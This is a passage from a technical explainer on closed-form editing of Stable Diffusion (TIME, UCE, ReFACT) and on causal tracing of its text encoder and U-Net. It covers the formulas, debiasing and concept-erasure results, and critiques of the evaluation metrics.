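| FID (lower is better) | 12.67 | 12.10 | 12.67 |
| CLIP score | 31.24 | 30.88 | 31.24 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. The team computed it, along with the CLIP score (here 100 times the cosine), on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Neither measure changed much, but specificity fell by almost 22 points, so the share of neighbouring images that CLIP classified as edited rose from about 10% to about 32%. A general caption set detects this damage poorly because few of its captions are close to any given edit.

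Edits also worked better where the oracle did, with a correlation of 0.73, even after the filtering.

Tuning did not remove the trade-off between generality and specificity. On a separate validation set of only eight entries, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 cut generality from 67.8% to 33.1% and raised specificity from 65.4% to 74.5%. Results barely changed between 0.01 and 10. $\lambda$ matters only relative to the squared lengths of the token vectors, so a value that halves the edit in the toy example may have almost no effect on a real one. Editing $W_V$ alone gave slightly better specificity (69.4%) and worse generality (59.8%) than editing both matrices at $\lambda=0.1$.

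The team also fine-tuned the text encoder toward the same targets for comparison. Each edit took ten minutes, and the harmonic mean of generality and specificity reached 52.1% at best, compared with 66.6% for TIME. Many of the images were incoherent. The experiment changed both the component and the editing technique, so it does not show that the text encoder is a worse place to edit. ReFACT, a closed-form editor for the text encoder, appeared later in 2023.

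Making many edits at once worsened the leakage. Summing 82 edits into one equation, with $\lambda=1000$, gave 89% efficacy and 75% generality, but specificity dropped to 47%.

### Balancing the genders of 35 professions

The same leakage caused problems when Orgad and colleagues applied TIME to gender stereotypes. For "A photo of a CEO", only 4% of Stable Diffusion's images showed women. They took 35 professions and edited each toward the less common gender, for example from "A CEO" to "A female CEO". They wanted an even split, so they used $\lambda$ to limit the strength of the edit. For each profession they searched for the value that gave roughly equal numbers of men and women on one validation prompt, then tested the edited model on five other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing". A CLIP model classified the figures as male or female, which Orgad and colleagues acknowledge leaves out non-binary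 people.

Their measure of bias for a profession is $\Delta_p=|F_p-50|/50$, where $F_p$ is the percentage of female figures. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when all figures have the same gender. The average over professions fell from 0.57 to 0.28, compared with 0.14 for a model whose prompts named a gender at random.

Results for individual professions varied widely around the average. The share of women among farmers went from 2.4% to 49.6% and among housekeepers from 99.2% to 56.0%. The edit overshot for teachers, from 84.8% women to 35.2%, and for lawyers, from 28.8% to 61.6%. Nurses barely changed, from 100% to 92%. The search selected values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 for housekeepers to a million for clerks, so an editor cannot guess the right strength in advance. Even without an edit, the balance also depended on the rest of the prompt. Women made up 36% of the images for "A painting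 of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace".

These figures come from editing one profession at a time. Editing all 35 in one model with a single $\lambda$ reduced the average bias only to 0.48. The edits interfered with one another, most strongly between professions with the same stereotypical gender. For example, making software developers more often female did the same to CEOs. Prompts that specified a gender were less affected, and "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7% of the time after edits toward men.

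### Listing what to preserve

TIME's penalty on the size of the change protects every direction equally, including directions that no prompt uses. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the editor name the concepts to protect instead. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and minimizes

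$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert \hat Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert \hat Wc_j-Wc_j\rVert^2 .$$

The second sum penalizes any change in the output for a preserved concept. Differentiating as before gives

$$\hat W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}Wc_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

UCE applies this to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. When a concept spans several tokens, UCE pairs only its last token with the last token of the target phrase, whereas TIME pairs every token. Using only the last token is reasonable because the text encoder's attention is one-way, so the last token can attend to all the earlier ones.

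The matrix on the right is invertible only if the listed vectors span the whole space. A short list does not, so Gandikota and colleagues add the coordinate directions $e_1,\dots,e_d$ to the preserved set, where $d$ is the length of a token vector. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later method for erasing concepts, writes UCE's loss with a separate third term that makes the matrix invertible.

TIME is the special case in which UCE preserves only the coordinate directions $e_j$, each with weight $\lambda$. Because the matrices $e_je_j^{\top}$ sum to the identity, the preserved sums become $\lambda W$ and $\lambda I$, and UCE's solution reduces to TIME's.

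MEMIT, the batch editor for language models, takes one more step. Put the edited vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $C_E$ and their targets in $V^*$, write $C_0$ for $\sum_P c_jc_j^{\top}$, and solve for the change in the weights. The preserved terms cancel, which leaves

$$\hat W-W=(V^*-WC_E)\,C_E^{\top}\,(C_0+C_EC_E^{\top})^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's update for a single layer, but the two methods get $C_0$ from different sources. MEMIT estimates it from sample text, as ROME does, and multiplies it by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets the weight of old associations relative to new ones. In UCE, the user builds $C_0$ from a list of names.

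Putting a concept on the preserved list does not fully protect it, and can change the outputs for other inputs. In the two-dimensional example, with the neighbour $(0.6,0.8)$ on the list and the coordinate directions at weight 0.1, the edit makes 87% of the desired change at the target, and the neighbour moves by 0.08 of the edit instead of 0.6. But the perpendicular input $(0,1)$, which TIME left unchanged, now comes out as $(0.56,0.44)$. This happens because the matrix is linear and the neighbour is 0.6 times the target plus 0.8 times the perpendicular input. If the target's output changes while the neighbour's stays nearly fixed, the perpendicular input's output must change in the opposite direction. Real token vectors have at least 768 numbers, so these compensating changes can fall in directions that few prompts use, though the formula does not guarantee this.

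Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a general version for one edited vector $c$. Write $N$ for the matrix that UCE inverts. A preserved vector $p$ then shifts, relative to the shift at $c$, by the ratio

$$\frac{c^{\top}N^{-1}p}{c^{\top}N^{-1}c}$$

Their theorem states this as a lower bound. Unless the numerator is zero, the preserved concept moves too. They compare the problem to fitting a line by least squares, where the best line need not pass through any of the points. Their own method constrains the outputs for the preserved vectors to stay exactly the same.

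### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

UCE handles several kinds of edit with the same equation, and only the edit value $v^*$ changes.

To erase an artist's style, the editor sets $v^*=Wc_*$, where $c_*$ is the vector for a broader term such as "art". The model then processes the artist's name as if it were that term. One example in the paper is Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who were suing Stability AI in 2023. To moderate a concept such as nudity, the editor sets $v^*=Wc_0$, where $c_0$ is the vector for the empty prompt, so that the word has roughly the same effect as no prompt.

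Debiasing keeps the concept and adds attributes to it:

$$v^*=W\,[\,c+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p\,].$$

Here $c$ might be "doctor" and the $a$'s might be "male" and "female", or several racial categories. TIME cannot handle multiple targets like these because it takes a single destination prompt. Each weight update has a closed form, but no formula gives the strengths $\alpha$, so Gandikota and colleagues search for them iteratively. In each round, the edited model generates validation images, CLIP estimates the current proportions, and the algorithm sets each $\alpha$ according to the gap from the desired proportion and solves the equation again. Once a profession comes within five percentage points of the goal, the algorithm moves it from the edit list to the preserved list so that later edits disturb it less.

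### UCE's results

Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists they could erase by drawing on a pool of 1,000. They erased some and put all the others on the preserved list. They then generated images for MS-COCO captions, which have nothing to do with the artists, and also measured LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the images that the original and the edited model produce from the same prompt and noise:

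| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to about 100 artists erased, the images still match their captions, although rising LPIPS scores show that they differ more and more from the original model's images. At 500, the model breaks down. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability. The experiment cannot settle this, because each additional erased artist also meant one fewer preserved artist.

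Another possible explanation is algebraic. If a matrix with 768 input dimensions sent 500 linearly independent vectors to exactly the same output, it would map 499 independent differences between them to zero, so its rank could be at most 269. A least-squares fit need not make the outputs identical, but sending hundreds of names to one target moves the matrix closer to this case and makes it less able to distinguish other words.

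When UCE erased ten artists, preserving 500 or more others nearly eliminated interference with artists on neither list. UCE also had less effect on unerased artists than three fine-tuning methods did. Limited training may explain part of that gap. Gandikota and colleagues capped fine-tuning at 1,000 steps or fewer when erasing many artists, partly because some of these methods damaged the model when they ran longer.

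"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" tests object erasure on Imagenette, a set of ten image classes that includes churches, French horns, golf balls and tench, a kind of fish. The researchers erased one class at a time, generated 500 images per class, and classified them with a separate network, ResNet-50. Before editing, ResNet-50 recognized the intended object in 78.2% of images. After UCE, the figure for the erased class averaged 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u, a fine-tuning method that changes layers outside cross-attention. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8% with UCE and 63.2% with ESD-u. Garbage trucks were the hardest class for UCE to remove, and were still recognized in 14.8% of images.

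This experiment had no preserved list, and UCE without one reduces to TIME's formula, so the preservation terms cannot explain the low interference. The classes are also very different from one another, so removing French horns without hurting churches is easier than keeping cats their natural colour when an edit makes dogs green.

Gandikota and colleagues measured gender bias on professions from WinoBias, a list built to study such bias in language. They used 250 images per profession and measured the deviation from an even gender split on the same scale as TIME's $\Delta$. The average deviation was 0.67 for the original model, 0.44 for TIME, 0.31 for TIME with preservation terms, and 0.22 for UCE. The preservation terms therefore account for slightly more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME, and the per-profession search for $\alpha$ presumably accounts for most of the rest.

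The loop stops editing a profession when its deviation reaches 0.1. The result of 0.22 is more than twice that, so some of the balance was lost between validation and testing. Some professions that were nearly balanced before the edit became less balanced after it. The deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.40 for counselors and from 0.15 to 0.31 for writers.

For race, the evidence consists of sample images, because Gandikota and colleagues did not trust CLIP to classify race. They also found that attributes are entangled, so balancing race alone can introduce a new gender bias. Of the images the model generated, 48% showed men for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person". Adding "successful" to "person" raised the share of men from 50% to 88%.

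The results on nudity were weaker. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 49% fewer images after UCE moderated "nudity". ESD-u achieved a 64% reduction but changed ordinary images more (an LPIPS of 0.23, against 0.12 for UCE). One likely reason so many flagged images remained after UCE's edit is that it changes the output for a particular word, while a prompt can produce the same content without using that word.

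Finally, the team combined style erasure, debiasing and moderation in one model. Its gender deviation was 0.27, slightly worse than with debiasing alone, and flagged images fell by 58%, a larger drop than with the nudity edit alone.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE among its baselines because UCE needs no retraining and applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections. Kim and Qi's *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that most evaluations check whether the erased concept is gone but do little to measure spillover onto neighbouring concepts, such as other painters whose styles may change after an edit to "Van Gogh".

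## ReFACT: rank-one fact editing in the text encoder

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, June 2023) edits the text encoder, which had been fine-tuned with poor results in the TIME experiments. CLIP's text encoder is built like GPT-2, so ReFACT can apply ROME's rank-one update to it almost unchanged. The update changes the second matrix of one MLP layer and leaves the U-Net, including its cross-attention layers, as it was. That matrix holds 0.24% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's parameters, compared with the 1.95% that TIME edits by the same count.

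ReFACT's running example is the prompt "The President of the United States", for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates images of Donald Trump. The model can already generate images of Joe Biden when a prompt names him, so the edit only has to make the text encoder represent the first prompt similarly to "Joe Biden".

### Finding the edit key and the edit value

To compute the edit key, Arad and colleagues run the encoder on several prompts that contain the subject, such as "An image of the President of the United States", and average the chosen MLP's inner activation at the last subject token. Averaging makes the key less dependent on any one context. They adopt ROME's assumption that the model retrieves a fact at this token, without tracing the encoder to check it.

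ReFACT makes a small error in its own example by naming "President" as the last subject token. That is correct for "United States President", but in "The President of the United States" the key has to come from "States". The encoder's attention is one-way, so the vector at "President" contains nothing about the country, and an edit there would also affect the president of France.

ROME chooses the edit value using next-word probabilities, which CLIP's text encoder doesn't produce, so ReFACT needs another method. CLIP was trained by comparing captions with pictures, using the vector at the end-of-sequence token to represent each caption. This token follows every prompt, and its vector can incorporate information from all the prompt's words. ReFACT therefore searches for an MLP output that brings the prompt's end-of-sequence vector close to the target's.

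The simplest loss would be the distance between those two vectors. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, Arad and colleagues found that a contrastive loss worked better. It also includes negative examples, such as "Donald Trump" and "A cat", that the edited prompt should stay away from. (The negatives may not be essential, since Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, later edited the same encoder without them.)

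Write $x_1$ for the edit prompt, $x_2,\dots,x_N$ for the negative examples and $t^*$ for the target. $E$ gives the end-of-sequence vector, and $E_v$ gives the same vector when $v$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The June 2023 version of the paper prints the loss as

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\frac{\exp\big(d(E(t^*),E_v(x_1))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(d(E(t^*),E_v(x_j))\big)},$$

where $d$ is Euclidean distance. Contrastive losses usually contain similarities, and if $d$ were a similarity, minimizing this fraction would push the prompt away from its target. With a distance the sign is right, because the fraction shrinks as the edit prompt approaches the target.

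Other details in the paper fit a different formula. The surrounding text asks for the edited prompt to be far from the negatives, but the printed loss measures every distance from the target. The appendix also says that the search stops early once a probability reaches 0.99, and that higher thresholds give images closer to the target. The printed fraction falls toward zero as the edit improves, so 0.99 can't be its stopping point. A softmax over negative distances would fit:

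$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(-d_1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(-d_j)}.$$

Here $d_1$ is the edited prompt's distance to the target, the other $d_j$ are its distances to the negatives, and the search maximizes $p$.

The difference matters once there are several negatives. Suppose the edited prompt is 8 units from "Joe Biden", 6 from "Donald Trump" and 14 from "A cat". The printed fraction gives about 0.002, which makes the edit look almost finished, because the large distance to "A cat" dominates the sum. The softmax gives 0.12, so the search would keep moving the prompt away from "Donald Trump". The softmax is more useful, and is probably what ReFACT's code computes.

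ReFACT then inserts the two vectors using ROME's formula. Like ROME, it estimates the matrix $C$ from Wikipedia text, although the encoder normally processes image captions. The search for $v_*$ runs for at most 100 gradient steps, and an edit takes up to two minutes on a data-centre graphics card, compared with less than a second for TIME.

### How the change reaches the picture

The new MLP output changes the vector at "States". In the encoder's later layers, self-attention carries the change to the tokens that follow, including the end-of-sequence token and the padding that fills the prompt to a fixed length. The U-Net receives these changed vectors, so the generated image shows a different person.

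Xiong and colleagues exclude the encoder's last layer because this route can't work there. No self-attention follows the last MLP, so a change there at "States" can't affect the end-of-sequence vector and therefore can't change the loss.

The loss covers only the end-of-sequence vector, but the U-Net also uses the vectors of all the other tokens. Two prompts could therefore have nearly the same end-of-sequence vector and still produce different images. Xiong and colleagues added a second loss, on the U-Net's noise predictions, to address this.

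The target can also be a photograph, because CLIP's image encoder produces vectors in the same space. This helps when the new appearance is hard to describe, as when a different actor takes over a television character. But the edit can also pick up unwanted details from the photograph. When Arad and colleagues used a picture of a woman to turn "A doctor" into "A female doctor", the edited model generated doctors with similar haircuts, hair colour, skin colour and poses. They found text targets more robust, at least when CLIP represents the target well.

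### RoAD and the comparison with TIME

TIMED, the dataset built for TIME, mostly adds an attribute to an object, such as blue to roses. Arad and colleagues wanted edits that replace a whole person or thing, so they built RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset. It has 100 entries, 90 for testing and 10 for choosing settings. (The appendix counts 46 roles and 64 appearances, which add up to 110.)

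A role entry might change "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William. The edit should also apply to "The Prince of Wales in the park" but not affect "Prince Harry". An appearance entry changes one object into another, such as an apple into an avocado. Each entry has five related prompts that the edit should affect and five that it should not.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a fresh copy of the model for each edit and one image per prompt for each of 25 random seeds. A large open-source CLIP model classified each image as closer to the source text or the target text. The baseline is the unedited model with the source prompt, and the oracle is the same as in the TIME experiments.

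| Dataset | Model | Efficacy (%) | Generality (%) | Specificity (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | Baseline | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 | 12.67 |
| TIMED | Oracle | 97.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 12.67 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 | 12.10 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 | 12.48 |
| RoAD | Baseline | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 | 12.67 |
| RoAD | Oracle | 98.1 | 96.7 | 99.4 | 12.67 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 | 17.56 |
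| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 12.47 |

ReFACT's clearest gain on both datasets is in generality. For example, after an edit that turned "Canada's Prime Minister" into Beyoncé, the prompt "Canada's PM giving a speech" produced Beyoncé in front of a Canadian flag. ReFACT has a large advantage in specificity only on RoAD. On TIMED, its specificity is about three points above TIME's and more than 16 points below the oracle's.

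RoAD was hard for TIME because TIME pairs the words that the source and destination prompts share, and prompts such as "The President of the United States" and "Joe Biden" share none. For roles, Arad and colleagues created an overlap by rewriting the destination as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". They found no natural rewording for "apple" and "avocado", so for appearances they edited only the vectors of the padding tokens. After some of these edits the model no longer produced coherent images, and the higher FID reflects this.

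They also tried making TIME more like ReFACT, by editing only the end-of-sequence token or by aiming at the bare target prompt as well. Neither version beat the first adaptation. They concluded that the methods differ because of which component they edit, cross-attention or MLP. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it used RoAD's ten validation entries and none of the versions had ReFACT's optimized edit value or its weight update.

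### A stricter test

An image can be closer to Biden than to Trump without looking much like Biden. In *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the comparison with a threshold. For each test prompt, they named the target outright, generated 50 images with the unedited model, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the images' CLIP scores. An image from the edited model passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below that mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a perfect edit would pass about 98% of the time. The threshold agreed better than the old comparison did with the judgments of Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model that is good at recognizing celebrities.

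Gu and colleagues also built a new dataset, CAKE, of 100 entries about people in particular roles. It adds paraphrases of the edited phrase, and prompts that combine two edits. Their results for the two methods, in percent, were as follows:

| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAD | TIME | 28.8 | 37.4 | 82.6 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 39.1 | 53.5 | 88.9 |
| TIMED | TIME | 84.5 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
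| TIMED | ReFACT | 65.4 | 70.9 | 86.3 |
| CAKE | TIME | 3.5 | 12.7 | 85.8 |
| CAKE | ReFACT | 33.7 | 42.5 | 31.2 |

ReFACT's efficacy on RoAD drops from 93% to 39%, and Gu and colleagues describe its images as moving towards the intended edit without reaching it. ReFACT still leads TIME on RoAD, but by less than before. On TIMED, TIME now beats ReFACT on efficacy and generality, so it looks like the better choice for changing a colour or another single attribute.

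The threshold is also flawed, because it passed 51% of the *unedited* model's images on TIMED's generality prompts and 14% on RoAD's. A long prompt describes much besides the edited subject, and an image can apparently pass by matching the rest. This may explain why ReFACT's generality is, surprisingly, higher than its efficacy in every row.

ReFACT's specificity is 31% on CAKE, much worse than on RoAD. One likely reason is the choice of neighbours. For an edit to "the president of the United States", CAKE checks "flag of the United States" and "currency of the United States", which end in the same token as the edited phrase. Their keys at "States" are probably close to the edit key, so the rank-one update would affect them too. In RoAD's example, the neighbour for "The Prince of Wales" is "Prince Harry", which ends in a different word.

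ReFACT also did poorly on paraphrases. Only 34% of its images passed when the prompt used wording like "The U.S. president" instead of the edited phrase. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the edit links one phrase to another rather than updating the model's knowledge of who holds the office. Their alternative leaves the weights unchanged and uses a language model to find and replace the outdated phrase in a prompt before the text encoder runs. This passed 91% of the efficacy tests on RoAD and 89% of the generality tests, with somewhat lower specificity than ReFACT (83%).

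Edits can also be checked without CLIP scores. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) tests edits in models that produce both text and images, and verifies each image by asking a visual question-answering system about the edited fact.

### Ninety edits in one encoder

Arad and colleagues also applied 90 edits in sequence to the same encoder, alternating between TIMED and RoAD. They repeated this with three orders and measured the results after every ten edits. Efficacy, generality and specificity fell only slightly. An edit that made daffodils blue survived the later ones, but an edit that changed carnations to foxgloves faded after 20, and the model generated other flowers.

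ROME computes every edit from the same Wikipedia estimate of $C$, which doesn't include the keys of earlier edits, so the update does nothing specifically to protect them. An earlier edit therefore survives only if its key overlaps little with the later ones.

Later tests found that ReFACT performed worse when one model received many edits. Xiong and colleagues changed classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into similar classes, and judged the images with a separate classifier. After 30 edits with ReFACT, the model could still draw other classes, but the edits no longer worked well. When Gu and colleagues put all of CAKE's edits into one model, ReFACT's overall score, a geometric mean of the separate measures, fell from 35.2 to 20.2.

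These results don't necessarily contradict the original ones. A slightly weaker edit can produce an image that still matches the correct text better than the other text, but scores below a threshold or is misclassified.

### Changed faces

Editing one feature of a person's face with ReFACT sometimes changed the rest of the face, so the image showed someone else. TIME preserved faces better on the same edits. Arad and colleagues tried editing other layers of the encoder, which helped slightly or not at all, and they did not identify the cause.

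The loss may partly explain this, because it pulls the vector for the entire prompt toward the target and has no term for preserving particular features. Such broad changes can also be useful. For an edit that made Messi a basketball player, the oracle often just added a basketball to a football match, while ReFACT changed the whole setting to a basketball court and sometimes changed the uniform.

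Meng and colleagues had seen something similar in language models and called it essence drift. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the creator of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model sometimes generated text in which *Sonic Drift 2* was no longer a game. This happened with both fine-tuning and ROME, but less often with ROME.

### Editing one layer at a time

ReFACT's layer came from a search on validation data. Arad and colleagues tried each layer from 0 to 10 and combined generality and specificity into a geometric mean, here in percent:

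| Edited layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | 77.7 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| RoAD | 89.6 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.4 |

ReFACT edits layer 9 for TIMED and layer 7 for RoAD, but the evidence for these choices is thin. On TIMED, layers 9 and 10 are a tenth of a point apart, and layer 2 is close behind. RoAD's validation set has only ten entries. Efficacy was at least 90% at every layer on both datasets, so an edit at a randomly chosen layer would usually have worked, with a moderate loss of generality or specificity.

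Facial expressions gave a different pattern. The team edited "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" toward happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or surprise, one layer at a time. They chose doctors because these prompts tend to give realistic portraits of people looking at the camera. For each emotion and layer, they generated 50 images, half of men and half of women, and measured the CLIP score between the images and the name of the emotion. The scores fell as the edited layer got deeper, for both image and text targets. The team concluded that lower layers encode emotions more than higher ones do.

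The best layer to edit seems to depend on the type of edit, though the emotion study covers only one occupation and relies on CLIP to recognize a facial expression. Low layers might have an advantage for any edit, because a change there passes through more self-attention before it reaches the U-Net, but in the validation search, edits on RoAD and TIMED worked at least as well in the upper layers.

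It is harder to say whether the lower layers *store* emotions. A successful edit at one layer shows that the rest of the encoder can use the change, but the original information may have come from elsewhere. Edits also succeed at eleven different layers, which is hard to reconcile with the single causal state that Basu and colleagues found when they traced the same encoder.

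## Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues traced both networks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to find out which parts make it draw a particular object, style, colour or action. They published the work in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. In the text encoder they found a single causal state, an activation in the first layer that brought the prompted content back when restored. In the U-Net, restoring many different layers could have the same effect, and the set of layers depended on the attribute. Neither result resembles the band of middle MLPs that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. The team then built an editor, Diff-QuickFix, around the encoder result, which makes the reliability of these traces important.

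### Restoring one layer at a time

Each trace uses the same three runs as in GPT-2 XL. For the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the researchers add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the model draws an airplane in a different style. They then restore one layer's output from the clean run. If Van Gogh's style returns, the layer counts as a causal state for style.

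The text encoder's 12 blocks give 24 layers to try, one token at a time. In the U-Net, the researchers restore a whole layer at every denoising step. Sorted by name, the 70 layers in their list are as follows:

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention | Cross-attention | Feed-forward | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-blocks (narrowing) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| Mid-block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
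| Up-blocks (widening) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 39 |

The feed-forward layers are small networks that follow each cross-attention layer and process every image position separately, like the MLPs of a language model.

The captions come from templates. For objects, Basu and colleagues combined 24 things with 7 places ("A photo of a vase in the kitchen") to get 168 captions, though at most 161 are distinct because their printed list has "tv" twice. They combined 80 objects with 7 artists or periods, from Monet to baroque, to get 560 captions for style, and the same 80 objects with 7 colours to get another 560 for colour. For action, they combined 14 animals with 4 actions (eating, running, sitting and sprinting) to get 56 captions. They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but mostly left these aside because the unedited model often got them wrong, and tracing can't locate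 an ability the model lacks.

### From CLIP scores to causal states

Basu and colleagues measured success by the CLIP score between the restored image and the original caption. They acknowledge in the conference version that this score differs only slightly between faithful and unfaithful images, so they used human judgments to set a threshold. For ten prompts per attribute, people marked each restored image as faithful to its caption or not. The researchers then kept the layers that succeeded on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP score, and used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute on the full set of captions.

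Suppose three layers pass the ten-prompt test for style, with average scores of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27. The weakest of them sets the threshold at 0.27, so a fourth layer that averages 0.265 on the full set doesn't count as causal. When scores are this close, the number of causal states depends heavily on the threshold. Meng and colleagues reported graded effects instead, so readers can see whether a layer falls just below a threshold.

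### Scattered in the U-Net, single in the encoder

In the U-Net, Basu and colleagues found causal states in all three parts, most densely in the up-blocks. They illustrate the differences between attributes with one causal and one non-causal layer for each:

| Attribute | Restoring this layer works | Restoring this layer mostly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A residual layer in the second down-block | The first cross-attention layer |
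| Style | The first self-attention layer | The last cross-attention layer of the down-blocks |
| Colour | A feed-forward layer in the second down-block | The feed-forward layer of the mid-block |
| Action | The cross-attention layer of the mid-block | The last cross-attention layer of the down-blocks |

Of the four attributes, the first self-attention layer was causal only for style, and the mid-block's cross-attention layer only for action. Otherwise, cross-attention layers mostly failed to bring the content back, which surprised the researchers because the text enters the U-Net only through these layers.

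In the text encoder, the only causal state for all four attributes was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token. Restoring it brought back the sandwich in "A photo of a sandwich in the room" and the running in "A deer running", while restoring self-attention a few blocks later did not. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger encoder, showed the same result in sample images.

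*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the short version of the finding, that visual concepts are spread across the denoising network but localized in the text encoder. There are reasons to qualify both claims.

### Is the encoder really unlike GPT?

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time when they traced language models, while Basu and colleagues restored one when they traced CLIP's encoder. The two studies therefore didn't measure the same thing, although Basu and colleagues describe their encoder result as a stark contrast to language models, where the middle MLPs matter most.

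Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much it matters whether one restores a single layer or a window of layers. (Activation patching means overwriting a network's activations with those from another run, and causal tracing is one version of it.) When they restored single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A window can block corrupted information from flowing between its layers, and several layers may jointly produce an effect that none of them can produce alone. The middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL might not stand out either if they were traced one layer at a time, as in the CLIP study.

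The causal state's position in the first layer of the encoder is also a little suspicious, because an effect this early may reflect how much the rest of the network depends on its first layers in general. Zhang and Nanda also saw large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL, and set them aside because the first MLP strongly influences that model's output on any task.

The U-Net's use of the text gives early layers a further advantage. GPT-2 XL produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the clean information has to reach only that position. The U-Net uses the vectors of all tokens, and in a corrupted run every token after "Van Gogh" picks up some of the noise through self-attention. Restoring the subject token in the first block leaves eleven more blocks to pass the clean information to those later tokens. Restoring it in the tenth leaves only two, and by then most of the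 vectors are already corrupted. A trace could therefore favour the first block even if the encoder processed "Van Gogh" mainly in later ones.

None of this contradicts the observation that restoring that one activation is enough to recover the content. But concluding from that observation that the first self-attention layer stores the knowledge requires more evidence.

### Leaving out the corrupted run

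Causal tracing measures an improvement over the corrupted run. In the conference version, Basu and colleagues define the effect of restoring layer $a_i$ as

$$\text{AIE}(a_i)=\text{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i),c\big)-\text{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{corr}},c\big),$$

where $c$ is the caption, $x^{\text{restored}}(a_i)$ the restored image and $x^{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted one. They then drop the second term because it is the same for every layer, and use the first term alone.

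The October 2023 preprint takes the absolute value of the difference, so the shortcut of ranking layers by the restored image's score alone can give the wrong order. Suppose the corrupted image scores 0.20, restoring layer A raises the score to 0.27, and restoring layer B lowers it to 0.10. The absolute effects are 0.07 for A and 0.10 for B, so B ranks first, but A ranks first by restored score. The two rankings are certain to agree only if restoration never lowers the score. The conference version removes the absolute value, so the shortcut preserves the order of the layers there.

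*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) estimates the contributions of components smaller than whole layers and finds "negative" ones that make a concept less likely to appear. Removing them makes the concept more likely. Restoring the clean output of such a component might therefore move the image further from its caption and lower the score. Because the threshold selects only high scores, the trace would group a layer that suppresses Van Gogh's style with layers unrelated to it. The paper also finds localized components within layers, which complicates the idea that knowledge in the U-Net is spread out.

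Even where the order stays the same, omitting the baseline hides the size of the effect. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the best single state recovered almost half of what the noise had removed. A CLIP score of 0.27 cannot be converted into a fraction like this without the clean and corrupted scores. A corrupted run on "A photo of a vase in the kitchen" still produces a kitchen, which matches part of the caption before the researchers restore anything.

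### Knowledge, or the picture itself?

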